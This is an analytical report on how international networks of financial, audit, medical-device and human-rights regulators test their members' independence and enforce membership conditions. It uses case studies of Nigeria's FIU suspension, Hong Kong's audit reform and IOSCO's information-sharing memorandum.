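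IOSCO's members have promised to do their best to put the principles into practice, and IOSCO publishes a methodology for assessing how far they have done so. To judge independence, assessors consider whether the regulator can do its daily work without interference from politicians or commercial interests, whether its funding is stable and sufficient, and how the government appoints and removes its leaders. They then grade the principle as fully, broadly, partly or not implemented. Regulators can assess themselves, but the best-known assessments are by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, whose assessors visit the country and interview officials and people in the markets.

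These assessments examine a regulator's circumstances in much more detail than the screening does, but less depends on the results. A poor grade may embarrass a government or help an official who is arguing for reform, but it does not remove the regulator from Appendix A.

IOSCO also admits industry organizations, including stock exchanges, trade associations and self-regulatory bodies, as affiliate members without a vote. Self-regulatory bodies police their own industry. In the United States, for example, brokerage firms fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which inspects and disciplines them. The affiliates have a consultative committee, which met during IOSCO's annual meeting in May 2026, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). Affiliates have no seat on the Presidents' Committee, which consists of the heads of ordinary and associate members.

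Affiliates also cannot sign the memorandum, because IOSCO accepts applications only from governmental regulatory bodies that are ordinary or associate members. This keeps private bodies from making requests, but they may still receive some of the information. A regulator can use what it gets from abroad to help a self-regulatory body investigate its own members. Under the enhanced memorandum, the regulator must first make sure that the body can and will follow the rules on confidentiality and use. IOSCO relies on rules about who may see information and what they may do with it, whereas IFIAR excludes industry. IOSCO's approach seems reasonable in an industry where self-regulatory bodies carry out some of the supervision.

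### Could the same procedure test independence?

Much of IOSCO's procedure would work for an independence test with little change. A secretariat can check for a list of board members and a set of accounts as easily as for a statute. Applicants would benefit just as much from seeing a draft report and from having conflicted reviewers step aside. A written finding that practitioners hold five of nine board seats would help a reformer in the same way as a finding about bank secrecy. The conflict rules would need to be stricter, however, because a reviewer with industry ties might be too easy on an applicant with similar ties.

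To test for independence from industry, reviewers would have to stop relying only on legal texts. A foreign lawyer can usually tell whether a regulator has the power to demand bank records by reading the law and any court decisions on it. Some parts of independence are also written down, such as the number of practitioners allowed on a board, but a reviewer cannot tell from a statute whether the industry in fact steers the regulator's decisions.

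A missing power also tends to come to light when another regulator asks for help. But if a regulator quietly drops an inquiry into a large broker, no foreign regulator is waiting for the result, and the people who know have little reason to report it.

Applicants also have more reason to be honest about their powers than about their independence. IOSCO urges them to raise possible weaknesses "frankly and early", which is fairly easy for a regulator when the remedy is a law that gives it more power. If brokers dominate its board, the remedy is to replace some of them. IOSCO's planning form assumes that the regulator's governing body will approve the answers before they go to the secretariat, so those brokers would have to approve the admission that they dominate the board.

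Independence can also disappear without any change in the law, through a single board appointment or a new fee agreement with a few large firms. IOSCO only loosely requires members to update their answers, which works well enough for statutes because they change rarely and in public. Checking independence would require new board lists and budget figures at fixed intervals, and probably interviews, which cost much more than having a team of officials read legislation.

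## How do other networks test independence, and what do they do when a member loses it?

Of four other networks, two can penalise a member for losing its independence: the Egmont Group of financial intelligence units and the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions. Both are mainly concerned with independence from government. The forum of medical-device regulators does not admit companies as members, but it does not assess how close a regulator is to industry. The board that monitors the IFRS Foundation, which publishes international accounting standards, re-examines its own members every five years, but independence from industry is not one of its criteria.

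The two networks concerned with government are still useful comparisons for IFIAR because they have enforced their conditions after members joined. IFIAR can suspend a member that stops being independent, but it has no timetable for checking whether members are still independent.

### Keeping companies out of the device regulators' forum

Medical device makers once belonged to the same network as their regulators. The Global Harmonization Task Force, founded in 1992, brought together national regulators and "members of the medical device industry", according to Surf Wiki's *Global Harmonization Task Force*. After the task force ended in 2011, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) succeeded it. DiAngelo (2024) calls the forum a "regulators-only group".

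The forum's voting members sit on its Management Committee. Under the forum's procedures (IMDRF, 2025), an applicant must be a regulatory authority with influence in its region. It must have been an official observer for three years, attended every committee session in that time and joined at least half of the working groups. It must also be able to chair the forum for a year, and all existing members must agree to admit it.

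None of these requirements concerns who sits on the regulator's board or who funds the regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, collects fees from manufacturers that submit devices for review, and the forum has no rule about the influence such fees might give them. The forum excludes all companies but assumes that regulators are independent.

Companies still take part in the work. Two international trade associations make up an Industry Group, which IMDRF says gives the committee "strategic and well-informed advice". The group can propose new projects, and industry representatives can join open working groups, some of which draft technical documents. When a project involves confidential information or regulators' own practices, the committee can set up a closed group, normally limited to committee members and official observers.

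This protects confidential information fairly well without an independence test, although a regulator that manufacturers dominated could attend every closed session.

The committee can suspend a member that neglects its duties or seriously harms the forum's work or reputation. Loss of independence is not a listed ground, so the other members would have to argue that the loss had damaged the forum. They first need a 75 percent vote to send the member a letter of concern. The member has three weeks to respond, and the others then need another 75 percent vote to suspend it, typically for six months. If the member has made significant progress by the end of the suspension, they can extend it once. Otherwise they vote on ending its membership.

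The accused member cannot vote at any stage, so the forum's rules probably make it easier to remove a member than IFIAR's 90 percent rule does. But the forum has no independence condition to enforce.

The committee sets no date for re-examining its own members, but affiliate members, who have no vote, must report every year on how they are implementing the forum's documents.

### When the industry pays the judge

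A financial ombudsman settles disputes between customers and firms such as banks and insurers, and those firms may pay for the service. Financial ombudsmen have had an international network, the INFO Network, since 2007, according to the Czech Financial Arbitrator's page *Cross-border disputes (outside EU)*. The Channel Islands' ombudsman, CIFO, says the network has about 60 member bodies and focuses on professional development and mutual support.

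The Ombudsman Association, a separate body for public and private schemes, does test applicants for independence. Under its *Guidance to the VC From OA Board* (2023), a committee assesses them on independence, fairness, effectiveness, openness and accountability. The guidance allows for differences in how schemes are set up.

Recognition criteria reproduced by FSCL (2021), a New Zealand scheme, include a test of independence for schemes that firms help run. The body that appoints the ombudsman, and to which the ombudsman reports, counts as independent if representatives of the firms under the ombudsman's jurisdiction are in the minority. This fills a gap in IFIAR's test, which does not cover who chose a regulator's board. At first, however, an existing office could gain recognition even if it did not meet some details of the criteria.

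FSCL has also had regular domestic reviews, in 2015, 2020 and 2025. The latest, *Financial Services Complaints Limited Independent Review 2025* (Moreau Hammond, 2025), covers six standards, including independence. Moreau Hammond interviewed the chair and every member of the board. But the board had appointed her, and a board with something to hide could choose an undemanding reviewer. A network that relied on such reviews would need some say in who carried them out.

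### Two tests of independence from government

A financial intelligence unit is the national office that receives reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other businesses, analyses them, and passes its findings to the police, prosecutors and other authorities. Some of the suspects will be politicians or officials, so a government has a motive to interfere. Foreign units also need to know that the intelligence they send will not reach a minister.

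To join the Egmont Group, a unit must satisfy the group that it is operationally independent and autonomous. The group's charter takes its definition of a unit from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. In the version published by the Egmont Group (2025), a unit must be able to obtain and use its resources free from "undue political, government, or industry influence". The test mentions industry, but nearly all of the detail concerns ministers and parent agencies.

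In July 2025 the heads of the units approved 18 detailed requirements, which they added to the binding charter that November. A unit may be part of a larger body such as the police or a central bank, but it must have its own premises and computer servers, and the larger body cannot reassign the unit's staff. Governments must appoint the unit's head on merit and can dismiss the head only for documented poor performance or breach of duty.

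AML Intelligence's *Egmont Group under fire for failing to back country FIU heads* (2023) reported that in two years at least eight heads of financial intelligence units (FIUs) had lost their posts early or had their reappointment stalled. Many others spoke of threats from political and business interests, and heads wanted the Egmont Group to do more to defend them.

The last of the 18 requirements is that anyone evaluating a unit should look at how its structure works in practice as well as on paper. IFIAR's entry test has no equivalent. But existing Egmont members have until 30 November 2028 to comply with the revised charter. Until then, the group will not review or punish them under the new provisions if they can show they are making an effort to comply, and it can grant extensions. It will be some time before anyone can tell how strictly the group applies the new provisions.

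The alliance of human rights institutions already judges its members' conduct. A sub-committee of four institutions, one from each of the alliance's regions, assesses members against the Paris Principles, a standard the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1993. Institutions that fully comply get A status, and those that partly comply get B status. Only A-status institutions can vote in the alliance, and they also have the right to speak at the UN Human Rights Council.

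The alliance reviews each A-status institution every five years and can hold a special review in between. If the sub-committee recommends a downgrade, the institution has a year to produce evidence that it still complies.

The sub-committee recommended downgrading Hungary's Commissioner for Fundamental Rights in 2021, and the office fell from A to B in 2022. The reviewers found that the commissioner had not publicly addressed the full range of human-rights issues, including the treatment of ethnic minorities, refugees and LGBT people. They took this as a sign that the office was not independent enough, which they could not have learned from its statute alone. An audit regulator would be harder to judge this way, since outsiders cannot easily tell whether a mild inspection report means that the regulator was timid or the audits were good.

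### Nigeria's suspension

Nigeria's financial intelligence unit used to be part of the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, an agency that investigates fraud and corruption. The Egmont Group's members suspended the unit by consensus at their meeting in Macao on 2–7 July 2017, excluding Nigeria from all the group's events and activities. The Egmont Group (2017) said it did so because the unit had repeatedly failed to address concerns about protecting confidential information, including intelligence from abroad, and because the unit's independence from the Commission was unclear in law.

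Nigerians had reason to take the suspension seriously. TheCable's *Buhari's anti-graft war suffers massive setback as Egmont Group suspends Nigeria* describes an earlier blacklisting that cut Nigerian banks off from correspondent banks abroad and denied Nigerians foreign credit cards. A former official told the outlet that joining the group had been "one hell of a struggle".

According to Sweetcrude Reports, a Senate committee wanted to put the unit in the central bank, while a House committee wanted to keep it inside the Commission with more autonomy. The leaders of the National Assembly's two houses settled the dispute shortly before the Egmont Group was due to discuss Nigeria again in March 2018. The Assembly then rushed the bill through to meet the deadline, according to Newspeak Online (2018).

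The group did not expel Nigeria at the March meeting in Argentina. BusinessDay reported that the group had made three demands, including a legal guarantee of the unit's autonomy and protection for the intelligence the unit received through the group.

Bloomberg's *Buhari Signs Bill Creating Nigerian Financial Intelligence Unit* (2018) reported on 11 July 2018 that President Muhammadu Buhari had signed the bill, and RegAlert's *Nigerian Financial Intelligence Unit Act, 2018* (2018) dates the Act to 29 June. The Act dissolved the unit inside the Commission (Channels TV, 2018) and set up a new one. The text reproduced by RegAlert describes the new unit as "independent and operationally autonomous" and makes the central bank its institutional home.

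In Realnews' *Egmont Group lifts suspension on Nigeria* (2018), a Nigerian legislator said the group sent a fact-finding mission in September, which visited the unit's office in Abuja without an appointment and inspected its facilities. The members lifted the suspension at their meeting in Sydney on 24–27 September 2018, more than 14 months after imposing it. The Egmont Group (2018) said the changes in the law had addressed the problems.

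The visit went further than IOSCO's screening, which relies on legal texts. But Nigeria's new law had been in force for about three months at most, so the inspectors had little conduct to judge. They could confirm that the unit had its own premises, but not yet how it would respond if a powerful politician asked it to drop a case.

At the same meeting, the members suspended El Salvador's unit because they could not be sure of its operational independence and autonomy. They acknowledged that El Salvador was already trying to change its law, but the work was unfinished.

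### How a network finds out

The Egmont Group reviews members in response to particular events rather than re-examining each one in full on a fixed date. Under its published compliance process (Egmont Group, 2015), any of five events can start a review, including a formal complaint from another member and new information that casts doubt on a member's eligibility. Members must report major changes to their structure or powers. When Germany moved its financial intelligence unit to the customs authority, the heads of the member units endorsed it again, as a new member, in July 2017.

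A poor grade from outside assessors can also start a review. FATF, its regional counterparts, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess countries' defences against money laundering, including their financial intelligence units. If they rate a unit partly compliant or non-compliant with the FATF standard for such units, the Egmont Group is likely to examine it more closely. The group therefore gets much of its evidence from other organisations' assessments.

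The group also collects figures on how members handle one another's requests. Under the 2015 benchmarks, fewer than 10 percent of valid requests should be pending, and fewer than 5 percent of responses should take longer than 60 days. Like complaints under IOSCO's memorandum, these figures would not reveal a unit that protected suspects only in its own country. Failure to complete the questionnaire that supplies the figures falls under the fifth trigger, as do unpaid dues and misuse of the group's assets.

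The penalties increase gradually, and the 2015 document stresses that "the goal is NOT to expel Members". The heads can issue a warning, or a warning of suspension that gives the member a year to fix the problem. A promise to reform is not enough to lift a warning of suspension. The heads can then bar the member from meetings or training, cut its access to the group's secure network, or suspend it. They expel a member only in the worst cases.

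The IFRS Foundation Monitoring Board instead reviews its members on a regular schedule. The Foundation is a private body whose accounting standards have legal force only where governments adopt them, so the board, a group of public authorities, approves its trustees and oversees their work. Under the board's charter, each member authority must be responsible for financial reporting in its market and for protecting the public interest. Its country must be committed to the Foundation's standards, help pay for them and enforce accounting rules. The charter does not require the authority to be independent of companies or accountants.

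Every five years each member assesses itself, and the board adds data from other sources. If a member does not meet the criteria, the others can suspend its vote. If it still does not meet them at the next review, they can expel it by consensus, so a suspended member could keep its seat for five years. The board also considers progress towards the criteria, which gives members another reason to be patient. When it added the criteria and reviews to its charter in 2013, it planned a review for 2016, according to IAS Plus' *Monitoring Board publishes revised versions of its Charter* (2013), so the first interval was apparently to be three years.

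| Network | Independent of whom? | Who checks? | How often? | What follows failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device regulators (IMDRF) | No test, but companies cannot be members | Existing voting members | At entry, then only when a concern arises | Letter of concern, suspension for about six months, removal |
| Financial intelligence units (Egmont Group) | Mainly government, though the charter also mentions industry | Secretariat, committees and heads of units, with help from outside assessors | At entry, then when one of five events starts a review | Warnings, limits on participation, suspension, removal |
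| Human rights institutions (the Global Alliance) | Government | Sub-committee of four members | Every five years, with special reviews in between | Downgrade from A to B, after a year to respond |
| Overseers of the IFRS Foundation (IFRSF Monitoring Board) | No test | The member itself, then the other members | Every five years, with extra reviews if needed | Loss of vote, then possible removal |

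### Why some networks test again

Outsiders care about a member's standing in the two networks that have penalised a loss of independence. The UN gives speaking rights to A-status human rights institutions, and Nigerians feared that suspension from the Egmont Group would hurt their banks. When outsiders value a network's approval this much, its members have a strong reason to withdraw it from anyone who no longer deserves it. By contrast, membership of the device regulators' forum seems to bring mainly work, such as chairing and drafting, and the forum's rules for keeping a seat are largely about doing that work.

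The influence may also run the other way, because outsiders have more reason to trust a status that a network can take away. Four networks are too few to tell which comes first.

Cost also affects how a network checks its members. The Egmont Group had 181 members in July 2025, according to the regional anti-money-laundering body EAG (2025), and could hardly inspect them all itself. The monitoring board has only nine members and starts with their own answers. That method is cheap and probably adequate for establishing whether a country uses a set of accounting standards, which is public knowledge, but it would work less well for independence.

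These networks can also downgrade a member or take away its vote instead of expelling it. Members may hesitate to expel a colleague they will need later, but these lesser penalties are easier to agree on. IOSCO similarly has a range of measures for signatories that stop cooperating, from extra time to termination.

Voting rules can still make it hard to act against a member. The rules of the device regulators and the monitoring board exclude the accused member from the decision, but IFIAR's 2013 charter does not. The Egmont Group decides by consensus, though its current charter lets the chair stop a single member from blocking a decision once the group has dealt with that member's objection.

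### Powerful members

The penalties for lost independence described above fell on Nigeria, El Salvador and Hungary, none of which is a major power. Nigeria is one of Africa's largest economies, so the Egmont Group penalizes more than just tiny states. Hungary belongs to the European Union, but its commissioner remained in the alliance with B status.

The Egmont Group suspended Russia in 2023, but the title of Comsure's *Egmont Group Suspends Russia Over War in Ukraine* (2023) gives the war as the reason. The suspension shows that the group can act against a major power when enough members want to, but not that it would do so because a minister had taken control of a financial intelligence unit.

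Newspeak Online reported in 2018 that the Sydney meeting was also due to discuss the units of Italy and Saudi Arabia. The Egmont Group's statement afterwards announced El Salvador's suspension but no measure against the other two. The concerns may have been minor, or the two countries may have fixed them. When a network deals with most problems privately, as the Egmont Group prefers to, outsiders cannot tell whether it has resolved a powerful member's case or dropped it.

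The United States is an awkward case for the monitoring board. Under the board's charter, a member's country should require or allow companies raising capital in its market to use the Foundation's standards, and the standards should be prominent there in practice. A country can also qualify if it has decided to move to the standards within a reasonable time. American regulators let foreign companies use them but require domestic companies to use American standards. The other members could accept the permission for foreign companies as enough, but it is hard to call the Foundation's standards prominent in a market where domestic companies cannot use them.

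The US Securities and Exchange Commission remains on the charter's list of members, and it can block decisions because the board decides by consensus. Expelling the commission would leave the board without the regulator of the world's largest capital market. The other members may consider that worse than interpreting their own criteria generously.

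## Do membership conditions make governments reform their regulators?

Hong Kong spent eight years moving the regulation of auditors from the profession's own institute to an independent body, partly to qualify for IFIAR, and then did not apply to join. IOSCO's condition had a clearer result, since at least 20 securities regulators gained powers they had lacked and signed the information-sharing memorandum. But some of them had reasons to sign that were largely unrelated to IOSCO, such as access to foreign markets, so the growth in signatures does not prove that the condition caused the legal changes.

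### How Hong Kong took audit regulation away from accountants

Before the reforms, the Hong Kong Institute of Certified Public Accountants registered, inspected and disciplined auditors while also serving as their professional body. A separate public body, the Financial Reporting Council, could only investigate suspected irregularities in the audits of listed companies. The law firm Charltons noted that this arrangement fell short of IFIAR's entry requirements.

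The Hong Kong government opened a three-month consultation on 20 June 2014. K C Chan, the secretary for financial services and the treasury, said that many people considered the system "largely a self-regulatory regime", according to the government's *Consultation launched on improving regulatory regime for listed entity auditors*. The Financial Reporting Council's *FRC welcomes the Government’s public consultation on proposals* (2014), published the same day, said that the reform should meet IFIAR's membership requirements and the European Commission's requirements for "equivalence", a finding that a foreign system of audit oversight matches the EU's own.

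Hong Kong had never qualified for IFIAR, but it had once had equivalence status with the EU. International Accounting Bulletin reported that Paul Gillis, a professor at Peking University, traced the reform to the EU's decision to withdraw that status because it considered self-regulation ineffective. The International Monetary Fund had also recommended improvements, according to Charltons' *FSTB Consults on Increasing Independence of Regulatory Regime for Listed Entity Auditors* (2014). So IFIAR's condition was one of at least three outside pressures, and probably not the strongest, because the EU had taken away something Hong Kong already had.

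By 2016 the government planned to give the council power to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. The council would have eight members, at least two of them with auditing experience. Levies on auditors, listed companies and investors would each cover a third of its costs. The Accountant quoted John Poon, the council's chairman, as saying that Hong Kong would be eligible for both IFIAR membership and European equivalence if the council consisted "of non-practitioners only". This was stricter than IFIAR's entry test, which requires only a majority of non-practitioners, but Poon was also arguing for European recognition.

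The government published its bill on 19 January 2018, and the legislature passed it on 30 January 2019, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Bills Committee on Financial Reporting Council (Amendment) Bill 2018*. Part of the case for the change was that self-regulation had made the territory ineligible for IFIAR and so hindered cooperation with other jurisdictions (Hong Kong Legislative Council, 2019). The government also wanted technology companies to list their shares in Hong Kong, according to the South China Morning Post's *With an eye on global technology IPOs*, and investors in those companies would rely on the auditors.

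Paul Winkelmann, the council's chief executive, thought the bill was too weak. In the South China Morning Post's *Audit watchdog overhaul will still leave Hong Kong trailing, says chief regulator*, he said it would qualify Hong Kong for IFIAR but not for equivalence, and would put the territory on a par with Botswana and Albania. He evidently saw little distinction in IFIAR membership for a major financial centre.

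A second law followed in October 2021. It gave the council further functions, including issuing accountants' practising certificates, and renamed it the Accounting and Financial Reporting Council (AFRC), according to the Hong Kong Government's *Accounting body to add functions* (2021). The new system began on 1 October 2022. If Winkelmann was right about the first bill, and the legislature did not weaken it, Hong Kong had already done enough to join IFIAR, so wanting to qualify cannot explain the second law.

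### Independence without membership

In June 2026 a legislator, Webster Ng, asked the government whether the AFRC met IFIAR's requirements and when it would apply. He pointed out that Singapore, Japan, Malaysia, South Korea, Taiwan and Indonesia all had regulators in IFIAR. Joseph Chan, the acting secretary for financial services, replied on 3 June that the AFRC had not applied, and that it had not begun to seek equivalence from the European Commission either. He said the regulator's independence and credibility "should not depend on membership" of any particular international organisation, and that the government had no plan to set targets for joining one.

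Chan did not directly say whether the AFRC would pass. In the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ10*, he described its powers as comparable to those of regulators elsewhere and cited a research report by the AFRC itself. IFIAR has not had to judge an application. A reviewer might ask about the AFRC's statutory duty to promote and support the accounting profession, which IFIAR's two indicators of independence do not cover.

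Chan said the AFRC had not applied because it had concentrated on local audit quality, cooperation with mainland China's finance ministry and developing the profession. He also listed geopolitics among the influences on cross-border cooperation between audit regulators, but did not explain how it affected the decision on IFIAR.

The membership condition gave Hong Kong's reformers an argument while the law was still under debate, and the officials who used it in 2014 and 2016 may have sincerely wanted to join the network. But the government has kept the reform and so far has not joined, which suggests that it had enough other reasons to want an independent regulator. Its failure to pursue equivalence also makes it hard to credit the reform entirely to the EU.

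A network also has no leverage over a regulator that qualifies but doesn't join. If Hong Kong put accountants back in charge of the AFRC, IFIAR would have no membership to suspend. Its members would also have missed whatever Hong Kong's inspectors could have told them at meetings, although regulators can still cooperate directly.

### From 26 signatories to 131

Most securities regulators already belonged to IOSCO when it created its memorandum in 2002, so a condition of entry could not affect them. IOSCO therefore set a deadline for existing members in its *Resolution of the Presidents Committee on the International Benchmark* of 6 April 2005. They had until 1 January 2010 to sign the memorandum, or to commit formally to seeking the legal powers they lacked. The resolution set no penalty for missing the deadline. It also required new regulators to sign the memorandum before joining.

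IOSCO had 26 signatories at the time. In January 2010 it announced that 96 percent of its 115 eligible members had met the goal, but only 64 of them had signed, and another 46 had promised to seek the necessary powers. The deadline seems to have led to more promises than new signatures. Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Completes Global Framework To Fight Against Cross-Border Market Abuse* (2010) named one new signatory, Tunisia, and 12 regulators that had recently made the promise, including those of Sweden, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates.

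The 38 signatures added between 2005 and 2010 also overstate the resolution's effect. When IOSCO adopted it, 54 members had already applied to sign. If that figure includes the 26 that had signed, another 28 had applications pending, and they could account for most of the increase. Regulators that were willing and nearly ready would probably have signed without a deadline.

The regulators whose laws fell short are a better test. In June 2010, A-Team Insight reported 67 accepted signatories and 43 more members that had been through verification but still had legal obstacles to remove. By the time of a 2014 resolution, IOSCO (2014) counted 103 signatories and 23 members that had not signed. Even if all 23 were among the earlier 43, at least 20 of the 43 must have signed by then, unless some had left IOSCO. To sign, they had to remove the obstacles that the reviewers had found.

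Of the 12 regulators that newly committed around the 2010 deadline, at least five signed between May 2012 and September 2013: those of Malawi, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina. According to DerivSource, which published IOSCO's announcement, Vietnam was one of the countries that changed their legislation to meet the standard.

The number of signatories to the memorandum reached 129 in October 2022 and 131 in February 2026. Mondo Visione reported that IOSCO welcomed Belize as the latest signatory in May 2026, so the total may have risen to 132. Regulators made 56 requests for information under the memorandum in 2003 and 5,532 in 2021 (IOSCO 2022), but these totals do not show how well the late signatories answer requests.

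### Taking away votes

In 2010 IOSCO stopped letting members merely promise to sign. It asked all eligible members to sign by 1 January 2013 and said it would publish a watch list of those that missed the deadline. In 2012, 40 members had still not signed, and IOSCO warned that it might limit their influence over its decisions. It published their names on 28 February 2013.

That September, 97 of the 125 eligible members had signed. Of the 28 that had not, 23 had formally committed to seeking the changes they needed. IOSCO (2013) then adopted measures against all 28. From 30 September 2013 they could not nominate candidates for leadership positions, and any already in such positions would have to step down from 31 March 2014. They would lose their places on policy committees from 30 June 2014 and their votes from 30 September 2014. Signing would restore these rights. IOSCO also offered the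 non-signatories technical help and political support in getting their laws changed.

The measures took away influence inside IOSCO, so they mattered most to regulators that had influence to lose. A regulator that chaired a committee had a good reason to lobby for a new law, but a small regulator that had never sought a leading position would lose little except a vote, and its parliament might not notice the loss.

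IOSCO also wrote the condition into its by-laws in 2013. Only signatories could become ordinary members, but existing ordinary members kept their status. Under the amendment (IOSCO 2013), a national regulator that had not signed could now join as an associate. The 2005 rule was stricter for associates, because it required new ones to sign too if they were their country's main securities regulator.

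The numbers do not show that the penalties worked. Eleven regulators signed between May 2012 and September 2013, before any of the penalties took effect, and the number of signatories rose by only six between the resolutions of 2013 and 2014. Some of the eleven may have signed because they expected the penalties. The members that still had not signed in 2014 were also likely to be the hardest cases, such as regulators in countries where parliament would have to relax bank secrecy.

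### Market access and the euro

Other bodies could grant or refuse benefits that mattered to investors and companies as well as regulators. India required foreign investors in its shares and mutual funds to live in a country whose regulator had signed the memorandum or a bilateral agreement with India's own regulator. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission expected foreign companies listing there to come from a jurisdiction with arrangements for reasonable regulatory cooperation. DerivSource reported that both rules were already in place when IOSCO adopted its penalties in 2013.

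Under rules like these, a regulator's lack of powers hurts its country's investors and companies, who can complain to the finance minister. Even a minister who does not care whether the regulator has a vote in IOSCO may care a great deal if local firms cannot raise money in Hong Kong. IOSCO encouraged such pressure in its 2013 resolution, which asked members to consider taking precautions with firms and individuals linked to non-signatory jurisdictions.

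However, neither rule made the memorandum essential. India accepted a bilateral agreement instead, and Hong Kong's rule referred to cooperation arrangements in general. A country whose investors cared about only one or two foreign markets could negotiate with those regulators separately.

Andorra had an unusually strong reason to sign the memorandum. Its monetary agreement with the EU, in force since April 2012, required its regulator to sign before the country could formally adopt the euro. The regulator signed in September 2013, after legislative changes. Signing was also a condition of joining IOSCO, which approved the regulator's membership that same week, but membership probably mattered less to Andorra's parliament than the euro did.

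### What the statistical studies measured

Roger Silvers, an accounting scholar and former senior economist at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, has written or co-written the main statistical studies of the memorandum, which examine what happened after regulators signed. Because regulators joined at different times, *Cross-border cooperation between securities regulators* compares countries that had just begun to cooperate with others that had not yet done so.

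Silvers (2021) found that cross-border enforcement was about three times as likely once the memorandum connected two regulators, after allowing for other factors. He reported this in *Outsourcing and third-party relationships*, a letter to the Financial Stability Board with his research attached. The cost of trading shares listed in both countries also fell. *The Effects of Cross-Border Cooperation on Enforcement and Earnings Attributes* (Silvers, 2018), an earlier account of the research, used public data about the US commission's cases. Regulators that bring few cross-border cases may have gained less.

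Lang, Maffett and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment*, studied how mutual funds around the world invested in countries whose regulators had signed. They found a relative increase of $110 billion in foreign investment in companies that also had a US listing, which American regulators could now police more effectively. But the funds were largely moving money out of other companies in the same countries. Lang and colleagues found no net change in investment between countries, though they acknowledged that their method was poorly suited to detecting one.

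In *Does regulatory cooperation help integrate equity markets?*, Silvers (2021), one of the four researchers on that study, then looked directly for a net change. He used an International Monetary Fund survey covering 88 investing countries and 203 destinations from 2001 to 2017, and found that the memorandum was associated with 11 percent more cross-border investment in shares.

His method compares pairs of countries. Singapore signed in 2005, which linked it immediately to Germany, an earlier signatory, but not to Austria, which it had to wait for until 2009. If cooperation encourages investment, Singapore's holdings of German shares should grow in 2005 relative to its holdings of Austrian shares, and the Austrian holdings should start to catch up in 2009. Silvers ran this comparison across all the pairs at once. In simplified form, his model is:

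expected investment = exp(λ × link + pair effect + investor-year effect + destination-year effect + other controls)

The link equals 1 if both countries' regulators have signed and 0 otherwise. The pair effect accounts for anything constant about the two countries, such as the distance between them. The investor-year effect accounts for changes in how much a country invests everywhere, and the destination-year effect for changes in how attractive a country is to all foreign investors. Silvers estimated λ at 0.105, and exp(0.105) − 1 is about 0.11, which gives the 11 percent. On average holdings of $16.8 trillion, this is roughly $1.8 trillion. The estimate compares linked pairs with unlinked ones, so some of this may be money that investors would otherwise have withdrawn.

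The pattern in the results is plausible. The increase was 5 percent for countries close together and 15 percent for those farthest apart, where investors presumably know least about local companies. Countries with capital controls saw no effect, since information-sharing cannot help investors whom the law keeps out. Silvers also shuffled the joining dates among countries at random 1,000 times, and only 32 shuffles gave a larger effect than the real dates. The size of the effect is less certain, because a more traditional way of estimating the model gave 20 percent.

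### Did signing cause the reforms?

A government that wants foreign capital might improve its courts, loosen its investment rules and sign the memorandum, all within a few years. Investment would then grow after the signature even if the memorandum had no effect. This is the selection problem, in which countries that join differ from those that do not, and the difference explains the result.

Silvers's comparison of pairs addresses much of this problem. Better courts in Vietnam, for example, would attract investors from signatory and non-signatory countries alike, so the destination-year effect would remove their influence. The comparison then measures any extra growth in investment from countries whose regulators had signed. Some other change could have appealed especially to investors in those countries just when the links began. Silvers found almost the same effect after controlling for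 trade between each pair, but he accepts that he cannot rule out such explanations completely.

Another of his tests measured how closely 54 national stock markets followed world markets in the year before and the year after their regulators signed the memorandum, and 33 moved closer. This is weaker evidence because each country has only one signing date, so the comparison cannot separate the memorandum's effect from that of other reforms the government made at about the same time. He did get a similar result after controlling for each country's long-term trend.

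None of these tests establishes why countries changed their laws. Silvers argues that the date of joining is close to random from an investor's point of view, because it depends on things like staff workloads and whether a country is willing and able to fix the legal problems that disqualify it. This supports his conclusion about investment, but a study of reform would have to explain why some countries are willing to fix their laws, and that willingness is unlikely to be random. He also notes that countries often pass new legislation to prepare for admission. This is good evidence that the condition shaped the content of those laws, but some governments might have passed similar ones anyway.

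Nor can the 11 percent stand in for the benefits of an independence condition, since the memorandum tests only legal powers.

### Which incentives mattered most?

Outside incentives probably did more than membership to persuade parliaments. Andorra had the euro at stake, and Hong Kong began its reform after losing recognition from the EU. IOSCO's penalties applied to the regulator, which usually wanted the new powers anyway and could not pass the law itself. This judgement rests on a few cases and on public statements by officials, who may not have given all their reasons. Most of the difficult signatories joined in years when they faced both IOSCO's deadlines and outside pressure, so the totals cannot be used to separate the two effects.

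The condition was still important because it gave outsiders something definite to reward. India's regulator could check a public list of signatories that IOSCO had already screened, instead of studying the laws of every country whose residents wanted to buy Indian shares. The missing powers were also the ones India would need if it had to investigate a foreign investor, so IOSCO's test matched India's own interests.

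IFIAR membership has been less useful to outsiders in this way. The European Commission's recognition was the most valuable available to Hong Kong's audit regulator, but the Commission had its own requirements, and Winkelmann expected the 2018 bill to meet IFIAR's requirements but not the Commission's. Joining IFIAR would not have restored the recognition Hong Kong had lost in Europe.

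## Does passing the test mean that a regulator is independent in practice?

Passing the test does not necessarily mean that a regulator is independent in practice. Britain's audit regulator comfortably met IFIAR's conditions in 2018, when a government review criticised it for being too accommodating towards the firms it oversaw. The American regulator also met them while some of its staff were passing inspection plans to KPMG. IFIAR's entry test covers boards and budgets, but most of the trouble in both cases came from how the regulators recruited staff and where those staff went to work afterwards.

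### The British regulator in 2018

Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) sets audit standards and inspects the audits of listed companies, banks and insurers. Paul Boyle, then its chief executive, was IFIAR's first chair. In January 2018 the outsourcing company Carillion collapsed, ten months after KPMG approved its accounts. Two parliamentary committees accused the FRC of being timid and too close to the audit firms.

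The business department, BEIS, asked Sir John Kingman, a former Treasury official, to investigate. BEIS's *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (2018) made 83 recommendations, according to the government page *Financial Reporting Council* (2018). Kingman wanted a new regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority (ARGA), with its own statute.

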